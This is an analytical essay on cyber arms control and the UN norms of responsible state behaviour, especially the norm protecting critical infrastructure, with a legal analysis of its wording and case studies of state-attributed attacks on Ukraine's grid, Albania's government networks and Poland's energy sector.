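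Conduct is easier to measure than capability, but that does not mean states should limit only conduct. They could combine conduct norms with controls on transfer, or with a ban on a narrow class of tools. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control for emerging technologies, including AI-assisted cyber operations, can manage competition without limiting development. This is a reason to judge each policy by the danger it reduces, whether or not it involves counting anything.

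### What governments have said

Even if the measurement argument were sound, governments could have chosen conduct norms for other reasons. The record of what they proposed and rejected is better evidence of why they chose them.

Russia mainly proposed prohibitions, such as its early attempt to outlaw "information weapons", and a prohibition doesn't require a unit for comparing arsenals. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes a disagreement in the last UN talks over whether states should promote using ICTs for exclusively peaceful purposes, which counting exploits would not have settled either.

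Ford's case against cyber arms control does not mention units at all. It rests on five objections:

- nobody can define a cyber weapon well;
- much of the technology also has civilian uses;
- nobody has found a way to verify a ban;
- controls could harm innovation and economic development;
- Russia and China use talk of arms control to justify controlling what people say online.

If a laboratory produced a perfect unit of cyber capability tomorrow, it might help with the definition, but the other four objections would remain.

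Ford does not discuss units, but this does not settle the question, because an official who thinks nobody can define a cyber weapon has no need to discuss how to count them. Other governments' statements do not settle it either. Australia's submission in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2011), a collection of governments' views, supports principles of responsible behaviour because they would help states cooperate and trust one another, and does not mention the difficulty of measuring capability. Dahinden quotes a Swiss government strategy for 2022–2025 that leaves the question of cyber arms control open but notes that digital technologies are not armaments in the traditional sense.

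On this evidence, the measurement argument comes mostly from scholars explaining governments' choices. Governments have collectively endorsed a different reason. In the United Nations report of 2025, states noted that technologies are neutral in themselves. *Cyber Stability Conference 2021* (2023), from the UN research institute UNIDIR, reports that participants at the event took a similar view, and it recommends concentrating on the effects of malicious use. If the technology is neutral, it makes sense to regulate what people do with it, whether or not anyone can measure the technology itself.

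### Other explanations

That reasoning depends on the technology having legitimate uses, as most hacking tools do. But toxic chemicals also have legitimate uses, and the 1993 ban on chemical weapons covers all of them except those held for permitted purposes such as industry and medicine.

Some cyber tools also have very little civilian use. Reinhold and Reuter quote a security company's analysis of Triton, which found that the program had no role in ordinary computer networks and existed only to affect industrial equipment. Dual use is a good explanation for the lack of a general ban on hacking tools, but a weaker one for the lack of a ban on programs like Triton.

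Inspection is a more serious obstacle, even to a narrow ban. Borghard and Lonergan think no state would open all its networks to inspectors, who would learn where those networks were weak.

States could spy on one another instead, as they did during the Cold War, when satellites photographed missile sites. But to look for a hidden cyber program, a state would have to break into its rival's networks. The rival could not tell whether the intruders had come to check compliance or prepare an attack, and might retaliate.

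States have nevertheless accepted a ban they could not verify. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspection system. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by accepting the ban. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret programme in violation of the treaty, which is a good reason to be cautious about another ban that cannot be verified. The precedent suggests that the difficulty of inspection matters most when states want to keep the weapon.

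American officials have spoken openly about their concern for free speech, which explains much of the opposition to Russia's proposals. But that concern cannot explain why states have not agreed to a ban limited to programs that damage power stations, since such a ban would not restrict speech.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports another American argument, that states need no new regulation because international law already covers their use of ICTs. This is a reason to reject any treaty, including one on conduct, so it helps to explain why the norms are voluntary, but not why they apply to conduct rather than to tools.

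The remaining explanation is that powerful states wanted to keep their freedom of action. The evidence is indirect, because governments seldom give this as a reason. Some of it comes from UNIDIR's history of the talks, according to which advanced military powers resisted scrutiny of their capabilities from the start.

American military plans give the United States a motive to prefer conduct norms to a ban on offensive tools. The U.S. government speech quotes a 2018 Pentagon strategy to "defend forward" by stopping hostile cyber activity at its source. Reinhold and Reuter describe a related American doctrine, "persistent engagement", as including the permanent deployment of cyber tools in adversaries' networks. A military with such plans would lose a great deal under a ban. But the Pentagon strategy came three years after the experts agreed on the norms, so it is better evidence of why the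 United States has kept its position than of why it first adopted it.

Russia's reported activity suggests that it, like the United States, wanted to keep its options open. According to the intelligence assessment that Ford quotes, Russia was positioning itself to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis while also calling for limits. Ford concludes that the Russian and Chinese proposals had more to do with controlling speech than with reducing the risk of conflict, though this is an opponent's reading of them.

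Talks between the United States and China under President Obama also fit this explanation. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, described them as seeking the first cyber arms control agreement, a ban on attacking each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Both countries would have kept all their tools and remained free to use them in a war. The difficulty of measuring arsenals could explain why the governments discussed limiting attacks instead of tools, but it cannot explain why the ban would have applied only in peacetime. That limit makes sense if both wanted to preserve their wartime options.

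Experts' views support the same conclusion. *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024), an announcement from the German business school ESMT Berlin, summarises an analysis for which Helene Pleil and colleagues interviewed experts. The main obstacles it names to cyber arms control are rapid technical change, the lack of agreed definitions, dual use and a lack of political will.

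The lack of a measure is a good explanation for why states have not agreed on numerical ceilings for cyber weapons, but it does much less to explain why they have not banned any. The difficulty of inspection and the wish to keep useful weapons explain that better, and they reinforce each other, because a state that values a weapon will demand strong proof that its rivals have given theirs up. A conduct norm requires less of states. Norm (f), for example, applies only to operations that are contrary to a state's obligations under international law, so a government can accept it, keep its weapons and maintain that any operation it carries out is lawful.

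## What the norm on critical infrastructure forbids

Norm (f) is the norm that most directly protects power stations, hospitals and water companies from another state's hackers. In the UN General Assembly's 2015 report it is one sentence of 38 words. An operation breaches it only by meeting all four of these conditions:

- A state conducts the operation or "knowingly" supports it.
- The operation is contrary to that state's obligations under international law.
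- The target is critical infrastructure.
- The operation "intentionally damages" the infrastructure, or "otherwise impairs" its use and operation "to provide services to the public".

No court or UN body is responsible for applying these conditions, so each government, including the one accused, decides for itself whether they have been met.

### Support, law and intention

The words "knowingly support" extend the norm beyond a government's own hackers to contractors, criminals and anyone else it helps. They do not cover unknowing help, such as funding a laboratory whose staff secretly attack foreign water companies. Only the government can be certain what it knew, so an accuser has to infer it from payments, orders or intercepted messages.

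"Support" has no agreed definition either. The sixth expert group's guidance on the norms, in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), gives no examples. The experts encouraged governments to put operations that may affect another state's critical infrastructure under "comprehensive review and oversight". A government that does this would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

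The condition about international law excludes the most. Arguments about it usually involve three rules:

- The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force, which lawyers usually take to require severe damage.
- The rule of non-intervention prohibits coercion over matters that are for a state alone to decide, such as its political system.
- The rule of sovereignty, where governments accept it, prohibits some intrusions into systems on another state's territory even without force or coercion.

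Britain rejects the sovereignty rule for cyber operations, according to *Drawing the Cyber Baseline* (Akande, Coco and de Souza Dias, 2022). Norm (f) refers to a state's own obligations, so British lawyers could find an operation lawful, and therefore not forbidden by the norm, when lawyers elsewhere would consider it unlawful. An international court could settle the disagreement, but only if the governments involved accepted its jurisdiction.

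"Intentionally damages" excludes accidents, but "otherwise impairs" may not require intention. In the norm, "intentionally" stands directly before "damages", and "otherwise impairs" has its own object, so one can read the norm as covering unintended impairment. In the summary at the front of the 2015 report, however, the two verbs share an object and "intentionally" comes before both, which suggests that both require intention. The 2021 guidance does not resolve the question.

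The norm's last phrase, about services to the public, most naturally applies only to impairment, not to damage. The United States, for example, counts its defence industry as critical infrastructure, but a missile factory does not provide services to the public. On this reading, wrecking the factory's machines could breach norm (f), but slowing its production for a day probably would not.

### Who decides what is critical

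States have never agreed on a common definition of critical infrastructure, and in the UN General Assembly's 2025 report they said it is up to each state to decide which infrastructure it designates as critical. The 2021 guidance gives examples instead, including health care, energy, water, education, finance, transport, telecommunications, elections and the technical infrastructure that keeps the internet running.

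National lists of critical infrastructure differ widely. Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, counted sixteen sectors in the United States, thirteen in Japan, ten in Canada and nine in Germany. Just Security's *"International Cyber Stability" and the UN Group of Governmental Experts* points out that the American "commercial facilities" sector includes casinos, campgrounds, sports leagues and film studios. The North Korean hack of Sony Pictures therefore counts as an attack on critical infrastructure under the American list, which other governments might not expect. Grigsby concluded that almost any disruptive operation would hit something on such broad lists.

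A broad list of critical infrastructure protects more targets on paper but makes the category less useful as a warning. Few governments would treat an attack on a campground's booking system like an attack on a power grid, and if a victim invokes the norm for both, other states may take neither complaint seriously.

Attackers may not know what is on a state's list of critical infrastructure. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from a European technology think tank, notes that many states do not publish their lists. The 2015 experts suggested that states voluntarily share the categories they consider critical, but a government may hesitate to do so in detail because this would also help an attacker. Some states are still working out how to draw up a list, and Kastelic reports suggestions in the second working group that developing countries would benefit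 from help with this.

Norm (f) does not require a state to designate a system as critical before an attack, so a victim could declare it critical afterwards. The attacker could reply that it had no way of knowing the system was critical.

### The missing word "peacetime"

The word "peacetime" does not appear in norm (f) or in any of the other ten norms, though many summaries describe norm (f) as a rule for peacetime. The Foreign Service Journal (2018), for example, called the whole set "peacetime norms."

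The idea of a peacetime norm comes from the American diplomacy that preceded the 2015 UN report. On 14 May 2015 Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, told senators that Washington was working on voluntary norms for states to follow "during peacetime". He explained in his testimony, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Cybersecurity* (2015), that states can use cyber tools at every level of conflict, most notably below the threshold of the use of force. Four days later, Secretary of State John Kerry told an audience in South Korea that such principles could contribute to "stability in time of peace", according to Lawfare's *Secretary Of State John Kerry On "An Open and Secure Internet"* (2015).

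Just Security reproduces the draft norm from Painter's written testimony. It is almost identical to norm (f) in the experts' final text, which came a month later, except that the final text refers to international law. That reference has some of the same effect as limiting the norm to peacetime, because different rules of international law apply once a war begins.

International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) permits attacks on military objectives if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A power station that supplies an air base may be a lawful target. An attack can breach norm (f) only if the law prohibits it.

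The results differ in two of the four cases in the table below. In each case, the target is critical infrastructure and the attack interrupts services to the public. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law.

| Operation | American draft, applied only in peacetime | Norm (f) as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful peacetime attack on a water company | Covered | Covered |
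| Lawful peacetime countermeasure that halts a port | Covered | Not covered |
| Wartime attack on a power station that is a lawful target | Not covered | Not covered |
| Unlawful wartime attack on a hospital | Not covered | Covered |

Calling norm (f) a peacetime rule therefore makes it sound stricter in peace and weaker in war than it is in the text. Several governments have treated the norms as applying in war. Kastelic reports that Ukraine, the European Union and others cited operations during armed conflicts as examples of states failing to follow the norms. But Interface classifies the UN norms as a framework for competition short of armed conflict.

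The wartime protection depends on governments agreeing that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations, and they agreed on this only in guarded terms. The 2015 experts "noted" four of its principles, "where applicable":

- humanity, which rules out unnecessary suffering;
- necessity, which limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires;
- proportionality, which rules out excessive harm to civilians;
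- distinction, which requires attackers to separate military targets from civilian ones.

Grigsby writes that China had blocked any mention of the principles of international humanitarian law in the previous group because it thought they would legitimise armed conflict in cyberspace. The 2021 experts called for further study of how and when the principles apply, and said that mentioning them did not encourage conflict. A government that doubts whether this law applies to its hackers can also doubt whether norm (f) restrains them in a war.

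### What the norm adds to the law

If norm (f) covers only unlawful operations, it seems to forbid only what international law already forbids. Grigsby raised a version of this objection soon after the report appeared, pointing out that the UN Charter already prohibited the use of force. The norm is wider than that prohibition because it also covers operations that break lesser rules, such as non-intervention, but those rules were also binding before 2015.

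The experts intended this limit. Paragraph 10 of their 2015 report exempts lawful action from all eleven norms, so norm (f)'s reference to law only repeats that exemption. If the experts had adopted the American draft unchanged, paragraph 10 would still have exempted lawful operations.

They said the norms were meant to set a public standard for judging conduct, and the 2021 experts added that norms and law "sit alongside each other". So a norm can be useful without creating a new prohibition.

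Unlike the general rules on force and intervention, norm (f) singles out one kind of target, critical infrastructure. The 2021 guidance names sectors and recommends national oversight of operations. Governments can follow that advice before lawyers settle what counts as an intervention. A victim can also cite a norm that its attacker has publicly endorsed.

Akande and colleagues argue that norms can show how states interpret existing law. In their view, calling a norm voluntary doesn't make the underlying law voluntary, because norm (f) would then make it optional for states to comply with binding obligations, which is a contradiction.

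Restating law as a voluntary norm can nevertheless help a government argue that the law does not exist. Britain has argued that because states described norm (c), on the use of their territory, as non-binding, there is not yet enough state practice to establish a binding rule. Akande and colleagues answer that all UN member states agreed in 2021 that norms do not replace or alter legal obligations.

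The objection that norm (f) prohibits nothing new is correct. The norm's contribution is mostly political, and it is smallest where governments disagree about the law, because a victim must still argue that the operation was unlawful.

### Territory, protection and assistance

Norm (c), on what a state tolerates from others, also depends on what the state knows. According to the 2021 guidance, a government that knows of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory, or is notified of one in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to end it. This includes attacks that only pass through computers in its territory.

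The experts did not expect governments to monitor all activity on their networks. A government that lacks the skills to act may ask other states or companies for help. It can acknowledge a notification without agreeing with it, and receiving one does not make it responsible for the attack. These reassurances give governments less reason to ignore warnings.

Lawyers call the effort that norm (c) describes "due diligence", and governments disagree about whether international law requires it. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. Akande and colleagues think this rule also covers computers, but report that Argentina, Britain and Israel reject a binding duty for cyber operations. According to Kastelic, the Netherlands, Iran and the European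 Union told the second working group that such a duty exists.

Under norm (g), which covers a state's own defences, each state chooses its measures. A government that designates more systems as critical claims more protection under norm (f), but also has more to protect under norm (g).

Norm (h) covers requests for help during an attack on critical infrastructure and requests to curb such an attack. The guidance suggests standard forms for requests and replies. The experts did not expect a helper to guarantee success. Grigsby considered this significant because requests between national response teams often went unanswered for days, and many of the contacts in an international network for urgent cybercrime cases did not answer the phone.

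Under norm (k), states should not attack those response teams or use them to attack others. The 2021 experts suggested that governments publicly promise not to misuse their teams, and noted that many states classify the teams as critical infrastructure.

The American draft of norm (k) covered activity "intended to prevent" a team from responding to incidents. The adopted text refers instead to harming the team's information systems, so an accuser can point to the damage without proving that purpose. The adopted text has no explicit condition about international law, although paragraph 10 still applies. Interface counts the norm among those that operators can apply most easily, but the text leaves unclear whether reading a team's files without disrupting anything counts as harm.

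### Hard cases

Norm (f) does not cover a hacker who copies a power company's engineering diagrams and leaves the electricity running, because copying neither damages the infrastructure nor impairs its service. Interface cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study in which international lawyers agreed that customary law does not prohibit espionage as such, though a spy's methods may be unlawful. If the spy's program crashes a control computer by mistake and homes lose power, norm (f) may apply, depending on whether impairment has to be intentional.

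Prepositioning means leaving an implant that a hacker could use to shut down the grid later. While the implant is dormant, it has not damaged or impaired anything. If altering a control computer to install it counted as damage, much espionage would also breach the norm, because spies alter computers when they install their tools.

The legal status of prepositioning is also uncertain. According to Interface, it could violate international law as a threat of force or even an armed attack. Neither description fits a hidden program well, because a threat normally has to reach the state it is meant to influence, and an armed attack normally has serious effects.

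An argument from sovereignty is more promising. The Tallinn Manual concludes that an agent who enters a country and installs malware there from a USB stick violates its sovereignty. But most intruders work from abroad, and a government that rejects the sovereignty rule would also reject this argument.

The guidance on norm (a) is broader than norm (f). It encourages states to refrain from activities that can threaten international peace and security, which could include planting sabotage software in a power grid. But the wording is so general that the intruder's government could easily deny that it applies.

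Cutting power to a city for two hours impairs a public service under norm (f), which sets no minimum duration or number of customers. Its legality is less clear, because a short outage without lasting damage may not count as a use of force, and the rule of non-intervention only prohibits coercion. A government that only wanted to show what it could do might therefore deny breaking either rule. If the outage were meant to force the city's government to change a law, the argument that it was unlawful intervention would be much stronger.

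A state might attack a ministry in one country with a program that then copies itself to a port in another and stops the cranes, though the attacker did not intend to damage the port. If norm (f) covers only intentional impairment, it does not apply to the port, however careless the attacker was. If it also covers unintentional impairment, the attacker may be in breach, provided that the operation was unlawful. The norm does not address recklessness, which would be the natural description of releasing such a program without a way to stop it.

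German law designates only some hospitals as critical infrastructure for cybersecurity purposes. Interface argues that an attack on a smaller hospital might not be irresponsible under a literal reading of norm (f), even if patients died. The gap is narrower than this suggests, because the 2021 experts mentioned medical facilities in general and wrote that their examples did not condone malicious activity against other kinds of infrastructure. Other rules of international law also protect hospitals of any size. National lists often decide which operators must meet security requirements, so they are a poor guide to what foreign hackers should leave alone.

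Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If a gang uses it to attack foreign hospitals, and its own government knows but does not stop it, the government's tolerance is probably not "support" under norm (f), though paying the gang or giving it targets would be.

Norm (c) fits better, but it refers to "internationally wrongful acts", a term lawyers ordinarily use for breaches by states, and a gang working for itself is not a state. The 2021 experts nevertheless wrote that governments should not let a "non-State actor" commit such acts from their territory, which suggests that they meant to include criminals.

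Norm (h) avoids the problem because it covers malicious activity against critical infrastructure regardless of who is behind it. The hospitals' government can name the gang and ask the gang's government to act. The gang's government can then no longer say that it did not know, but it can still call the request inappropriate or the evidence weak. According to Grigsby, Russia secured a late addition to the 2015 report stating that an attack's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

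### Interface's seven red flags

Interface proposes a more precise standard for operations below the level of armed conflict. It lists seven "red flags", each of which marks an operation as irresponsible. Attackers should avoid them, and victims should respond firmly when attackers do not.

| Red flag | What raises it | Does norm (f) cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Injury or death, even if indirect or unintended | Only if the operation is unlawful and hits critical infrastructure |
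| Psychological harm | Spreading fear widely, by design or through reckless disregard | Only if it also unlawfully damages infrastructure or impairs public services |
| Political interference | Tampering with votes, or leaking stolen files to sway an election | Possibly the tampering, if election systems count as critical; not the leak |
| Physical disruption | Destroying equipment or seriously disrupting physical systems | Yes, if the operation is unlawful and the target critical |
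| Civilian prepositioning | Placing malware or keeping access in order to disrupt services later | Not clearly |
| Military preparation | Disabling military systems such as air defences, or preparing to | Not the preparation; damage only if the system counts as critical |
| Loss of control | Releasing self-spreading code without safeguards, or leaving hackers unsupervised | Uncertain if the harm was unintended |

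The red flags resolve several of the hard cases. An attack that injures patients is a red flag whether or not the hospital is on a national list. Prepositioning and code that spreads out of control each have their own flag. A victim does not first have to prove that the operation was unlawful.

The flag for civilian prepositioning still depends on the intruder's purpose, which Interface concedes is often impossible to establish. It recommends looking at the target and the tools. Malware made for industrial equipment, or a system for activating many implants at once, suggests planned disruption. Interface also counts a modular design as a sign if the operator could add a data-wiping function, but a spy might want a modular tool for ordinary reasons. An intruder who uses stolen passwords and the network's own software may leave no malware to examine.

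Interface avoids the problem for electricity grids by treating any operation against them as inherently irresponsible, which would make spying on them irresponsible too. The flag for psychological harm is vaguer because, as Interface acknowledges, whether an operation frightens people depends partly on media coverage and the society affected.

Mistakes could be dangerous because the flags are supposed to trigger a response, which Interface says can range from diplomatic protests and sanctions to, in extreme cases, military force. Interface also suggests that a victim may sometimes disable an attacker's systems before an operation takes full effect. If the intruder was only spying, the victim would be the first to disrupt anything.

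No group of states has agreed to the red flags. Interface developed them with a working group of 38 researchers and practitioners, through 34 interviews, a survey with 29 responses and a workshop. The group paid particular attention to Chinese state-backed campaigns, which gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the red flags. But the examples also include the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and malware in Russia's power grid, so the standard would restrict China's rivals too.

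Interface hopes the flags will become politically binding as victims respond consistently to violations. The flag for military preparation will be the hardest to establish this way, because armed forces that expect to use cyber operations in a war have to find a way into the enemy's systems beforehand. A government that punished its rivals for doing so would be under pressure to stop doing it itself.

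## Attacks on infrastructure since 2015 and how they were judged

No UN body rules on breaches of the norms, so victims already do most of the enforcing, as Interface wants them to do for its red flags. The victim's engineers have to detect the intrusion, investigators have to trace it, and a government then decides whether to accept their findings and what to say in public. A case can end at any of these steps, so the public record contains only operations that somebody found, traced and chose to disclose.

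### From detection to a public accusation

Detection can take months, partly because attackers destroy evidence. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked wind farms, solar farms and a large combined heat and power plant in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, dates the first suspicious activity in the plant's network to March 2025 or soon after. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers reset the firewalls to factory settings, and investigators could not recover complete logs from any of them. The attackers also hit a second, smaller plant, but the public did not learn what had happened there until August 2026, when CERT Polska published its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Investigators needed more than three months to work out that the hackers had come in through a private mobile data network.

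Technical attribution means comparing the traces of an attack with those of earlier ones. After hackers attacked Albania's government networks in July 2022, Microsoft (2022) investigated at the government's request and blamed Iran, for reasons that included these:

- The attackers operated out of Iran.
- The intruders who copied data used tools that known Iranian hackers had used before.
- Those intruders had also gone after countries and industries of interest to Iran.
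- A known Iranian group had used the wiper's code.
- The ransomware carried the same digital certificate as other Iranian tools.

Each item is weak evidence on its own, because hackers can copy or steal one another's tools. The certificate is stronger evidence than most, since Microsoft found it on only 15 other files and concluded that unrelated groups were probably not sharing it.

Investigators can agree on which country was behind an attack but disagree about which of its agencies was responsible. In the Polish case, CERT Polska matched the attackers' servers and hijacked routers to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) links that group to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), and reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos had blamed a different group with moderate confidence. CERT Polska saw similarities between one of the wipers and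 the tools of Sandworm, another group that researchers link to Russia, but considered them too weak to identify the attackers. A language model had probably written most of a second wiper, which had no distinctive features and so did not help with attribution.

Political attribution is a government's decision to hold another state responsible. Officials can use secret intelligence that companies lack, but they must also consider the consequences of an accusation. In January 2026, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that Russian intelligence services might have been involved, without giving hard evidence, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. The formal accusation came on 13 July, 196 days after the attack, while Albania took 54 days to accuse Iran.

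A government also has to decide how closely the hackers were connected to the state. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Officials often use the phrase "linked to" a state, which can mean much less. *Cyber / Russia*, the EU's statement of 13 July, says that Centre 16 itself carried out the sabotage in Poland. It describes a wider circle of criminals, activists and companies as "linked to Russia, including actors operating under its instructions, direction or control".

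Finally, a government decides what to say. It can condemn an operation without claiming that it broke any rule, or it can cite international law, the UN norms or both. On the day of the Polish attribution, the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) condemned the same FSB centre for spying on the email accounts of the armed forces ministry. Copying emails does not breach norm (f), so the number of official condemnations would be a poor measure of the number of breaches.

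### Norm (b) and the dispute over evidence

Norm (b), on considering all the relevant information about an incident, applies mainly to the accusing state. For example, the attack on Albania was at first thought to be Russian, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania cuts diplomatic ties with Iran over cyberattack that downed government sites*. If Albania had expelled Russian diplomats in the first week, it would have punished the wrong country.

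At the July 2026 plenary of the Global Mechanism, the European Union's delegate explained how the EU applies the norm. The delegate said that agencies and member states first build a shared picture of an incident (transcript in United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). The 27 governments can then choose a response in proportion to the scope, scale, duration, intensity, complexity, sophistication and impact of the activity. Attribution is one option among several, so the EU can respond to an attack without naming the attacker.

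Norm (b) does not specify how much evidence an accuser must publish. The experts wrote in 2015 that states should substantiate their accusations, but did not say to whom or to what standard. According to the Albanian government, Prime Minister Edi Rama called the evidence against Iran irrefutable and said his government had shared it with NATO members and other friendly countries. Governments have a practical reason to withhold some evidence, because publishing all of it would help attackers avoid detection.

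Secrecy makes denial easier. In May 2023, Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of five countries reported Chinese malware in American infrastructure, and China replied that the claim lacked evidence. The exchange appears in *Carta de fecha 6 de junio de 2023 dirigida a la Presidencia* (Hoxha, 2023), a collection of speeches from a Security Council meeting that May, submitted by Albania's UN ambassador.

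Technical reports let outsiders check part of the evidence about who carried out an attack. *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania*, published by the American agencies FBI and CISA in September 2022, includes a timeline, file names and digital fingerprints of the malicious programs. Any specialist can compare those with other samples. But such details are much more useful for connecting attacks to each other than for showing who ordered them, so attributing a hacking group's attack to a government usually requires evidence that outsiders cannot check.

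Albania and the United States had called the Security Council meeting partly to create a role for the Council. They argued that it could reduce the risk of conflict by identifying and condemning conduct that breached the norms, according to *Arria-formula Meeting on “The Responsibility and Responsiveness of States to Cyberattacks”* (2023) by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. Russia maintained that the General Assembly's working group was the main place for the subject, and objected to a broadcast of the meeting on the UN's own channel. The meeting was informal and could not adopt a decision. Even in a formal meeting, any of the five permanent members, including Russia and China, could veto a resolution.

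### A test of five questions

Without a referee, anyone who wants to judge the record has to apply norm (f) to what is publicly known. Five questions cover most of it:

1. Was the target critical infrastructure?
2. Did the operation damage the target or impair its service?
3. Did the attackers intend that?
4. Was a state responsible?
5. Was there an armed conflict between the states involved?

The fifth question affects which law applies. Outside an armed conflict, a state has few lawful grounds for sabotaging another's essential services, mainly self-defence and countermeasures. During a conflict, it may attack military objectives, so whether an attack is lawful depends on what the target was used for.

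A case counts here as a clear breach if the answers to the first four questions are yes and nothing public suggests a lawful justification. A case is arguable if an important answer is in serious doubt, and outside the norm if there was no damage or impairment. "Yes" on state responsibility means that several governments have accused the state and public evidence supports the accusation, though a court need not have agreed.

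Russia, Iran and China have denied responsibility in the cases below where other governments accused them. None has argued that it carried out the operation lawfully, so the condition about international law, which looks like the biggest loophole in the norm as written, has hardly been tested.

The first table gives the facts and the second applies the test.

| Case | Main effect | Who blamed whom | Did a government cite the UN norms? |
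|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 23 December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power, some for six hours | Ukraine, Britain and the United States blamed Russia | Not in the American criminal charges |
| Ukraine, 17 December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv lost power for an hour | Ukraine, Britain and the United States blamed Russia | Not in the American criminal charges |
| Iran, 26 October 2021 | A payment system failed at about 4,300 petrol stations | Iranian officials blamed Israel and the United States | Not known |
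| Viasat, 24 February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems stopped working in Europe | The EU, Britain, the United States and others blamed Russia | Yes, the EU in general terms |
| Albania, 15 July 2022 | Government websites and services went offline | Albania, the United States and others blamed Iran | Yes, the United States, on infrastructure |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in May 2023 | Hackers gained access to American infrastructure, with no known disruption | The United States and four allies blamed China | Not in the technical advisories |
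| Norway, April 2025 | A dam released an extra 500 litres of water a second for four hours | Norway linked the hack to Russia | Not known |
| Poland, 29 December 2025 | At least 30 wind and solar farms lost communications, and a turbine stopped | Poland, the EU and Britain blamed Russia | Yes, Poland and the EU in general terms |

| Case | Critical? | Damage or impairment? | Intended? | State responsible? | Armed conflict? | Result |
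|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clear breach |
| Ukraine 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clear breach |
| Iran 2021 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Unproven | No open one | Arguable |
| Viasat 2022 | Probably | Yes | In Ukraine, yes; elsewhere, unclear | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Albania 2022 | Yes, in Albania's view | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Clear breach |
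| Volt Typhoon | Yes | No | Possibly, at a later date | Yes | No | Outside the norm |
| Norway 2025 | Unclear | Slight | Yes | Unclear | No | Arguable |
| Poland 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Clear breach |

### The Ukrainian power grid

The first Ukrainian blackout began on 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly adopted the resolution endorsing the eleven norms. Hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also erased data on the companies' computers and disabled equipment that staff needed to operate the substations remotely. Engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

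A year later, hackers attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv. This time they used Industroyer, a program that could send commands to the breakers automatically.

Ukraine blamed Russia within days of the first attack. Britain publicly attributed both attacks to Russian military intelligence in early 2020, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers that October, nearly five years after the first blackout. Criminal charges rest on domestic law, so prosecutors had no reason to mention a voluntary UN norm.

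Russia had occupied Crimea in 2014 and was backing forces in eastern Ukraine, so there is a good case that the law of armed conflict applied. But the 2015 blackout hit ordinary customers far from the fighting, and Russia has never claimed that the power companies were military objectives. The 2016 blackout is harder to judge, because some lawyers doubt that an hour without power amounts to an "attack" under that law. However, Industroyer contained a component for disabling protective equipment, which suggests that its makers intended to do more than cut the power.

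### Albania

The attack on Albania is the best case for studying the norm on infrastructure, because no war complicated the law and a government explicitly said Iran had disregarded the norm.

The operation began as espionage. According to Microsoft, hackers probably entered a government network in May 2021 through an unpatched server. One group copied email from October 2021 to January 2022, and a second did so from November 2021 to May 2022. The FBI and CISA report that the intruders explored the network and collected passwords in May and June 2022. If they had left then, norm (f) would not have covered the operation, although they already had the access they needed for sabotage.

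On 15 July the attackers released a program that encrypted files and left a ransom note. When defenders began to respond, the attackers deployed a wiper, and over about eight hours they connected from one government server to a series of other machines. Three days later, a group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility. It then published stolen files for weeks, and once polled its followers on what to release next.

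In their messages, the attackers asked why Albanians' taxes should be spent on "terrorists", meaning the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition group with a large camp in Albania. Their logo mocked Predatory Sparrow, a hacking group that Iran associates with Israel and that had attacked Iranian companies and agencies. Microsoft concluded that Iran probably meant the operation as retaliation for those attacks.

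**Was the target critical?** The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022) says that Albania regards the affected government networks as critical infrastructure. It does not say whether Albania had designated them before the attack, and the norm does not require it to have done so. Albania had moved most government services online a few months before the attack, bne IntelliNews reported, so people depended on these networks much more than they had a year before.

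**Did the operation damage or impair it?** The White House said the attack destroyed government data and disrupted public services. Rama called the damage minimal compared with the attackers' aims, and said all systems were working again and no data had been permanently wiped. They could both be right if Albania restored the wiped files from copies. Microsoft put the total impact on the network at less than 10%, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft*. Norm (f) doesn't require permanent damage, and nobody disputes that public services went offline.

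The attackers intended to cause damage. They used a wiper, which has no use in espionage, and they tried to do more harm than they did. The FBI and CISA found that the encryption program was meant to run a script that would delete Windows' built-in backup copies, but a missing backslash in the code prevented it from running.

**Was a state responsible?** Microsoft had high confidence that the Iranian government sponsored the attackers. It had only moderate confidence that those who broke in and stole the data were connected to a group that others had publicly linked to Iran's intelligence ministry. Another country could in theory have imitated Iranian hackers, but Microsoft thought this less likely because the messages mirrored earlier attacks on Iran in such detail. Iran denied the accusation.

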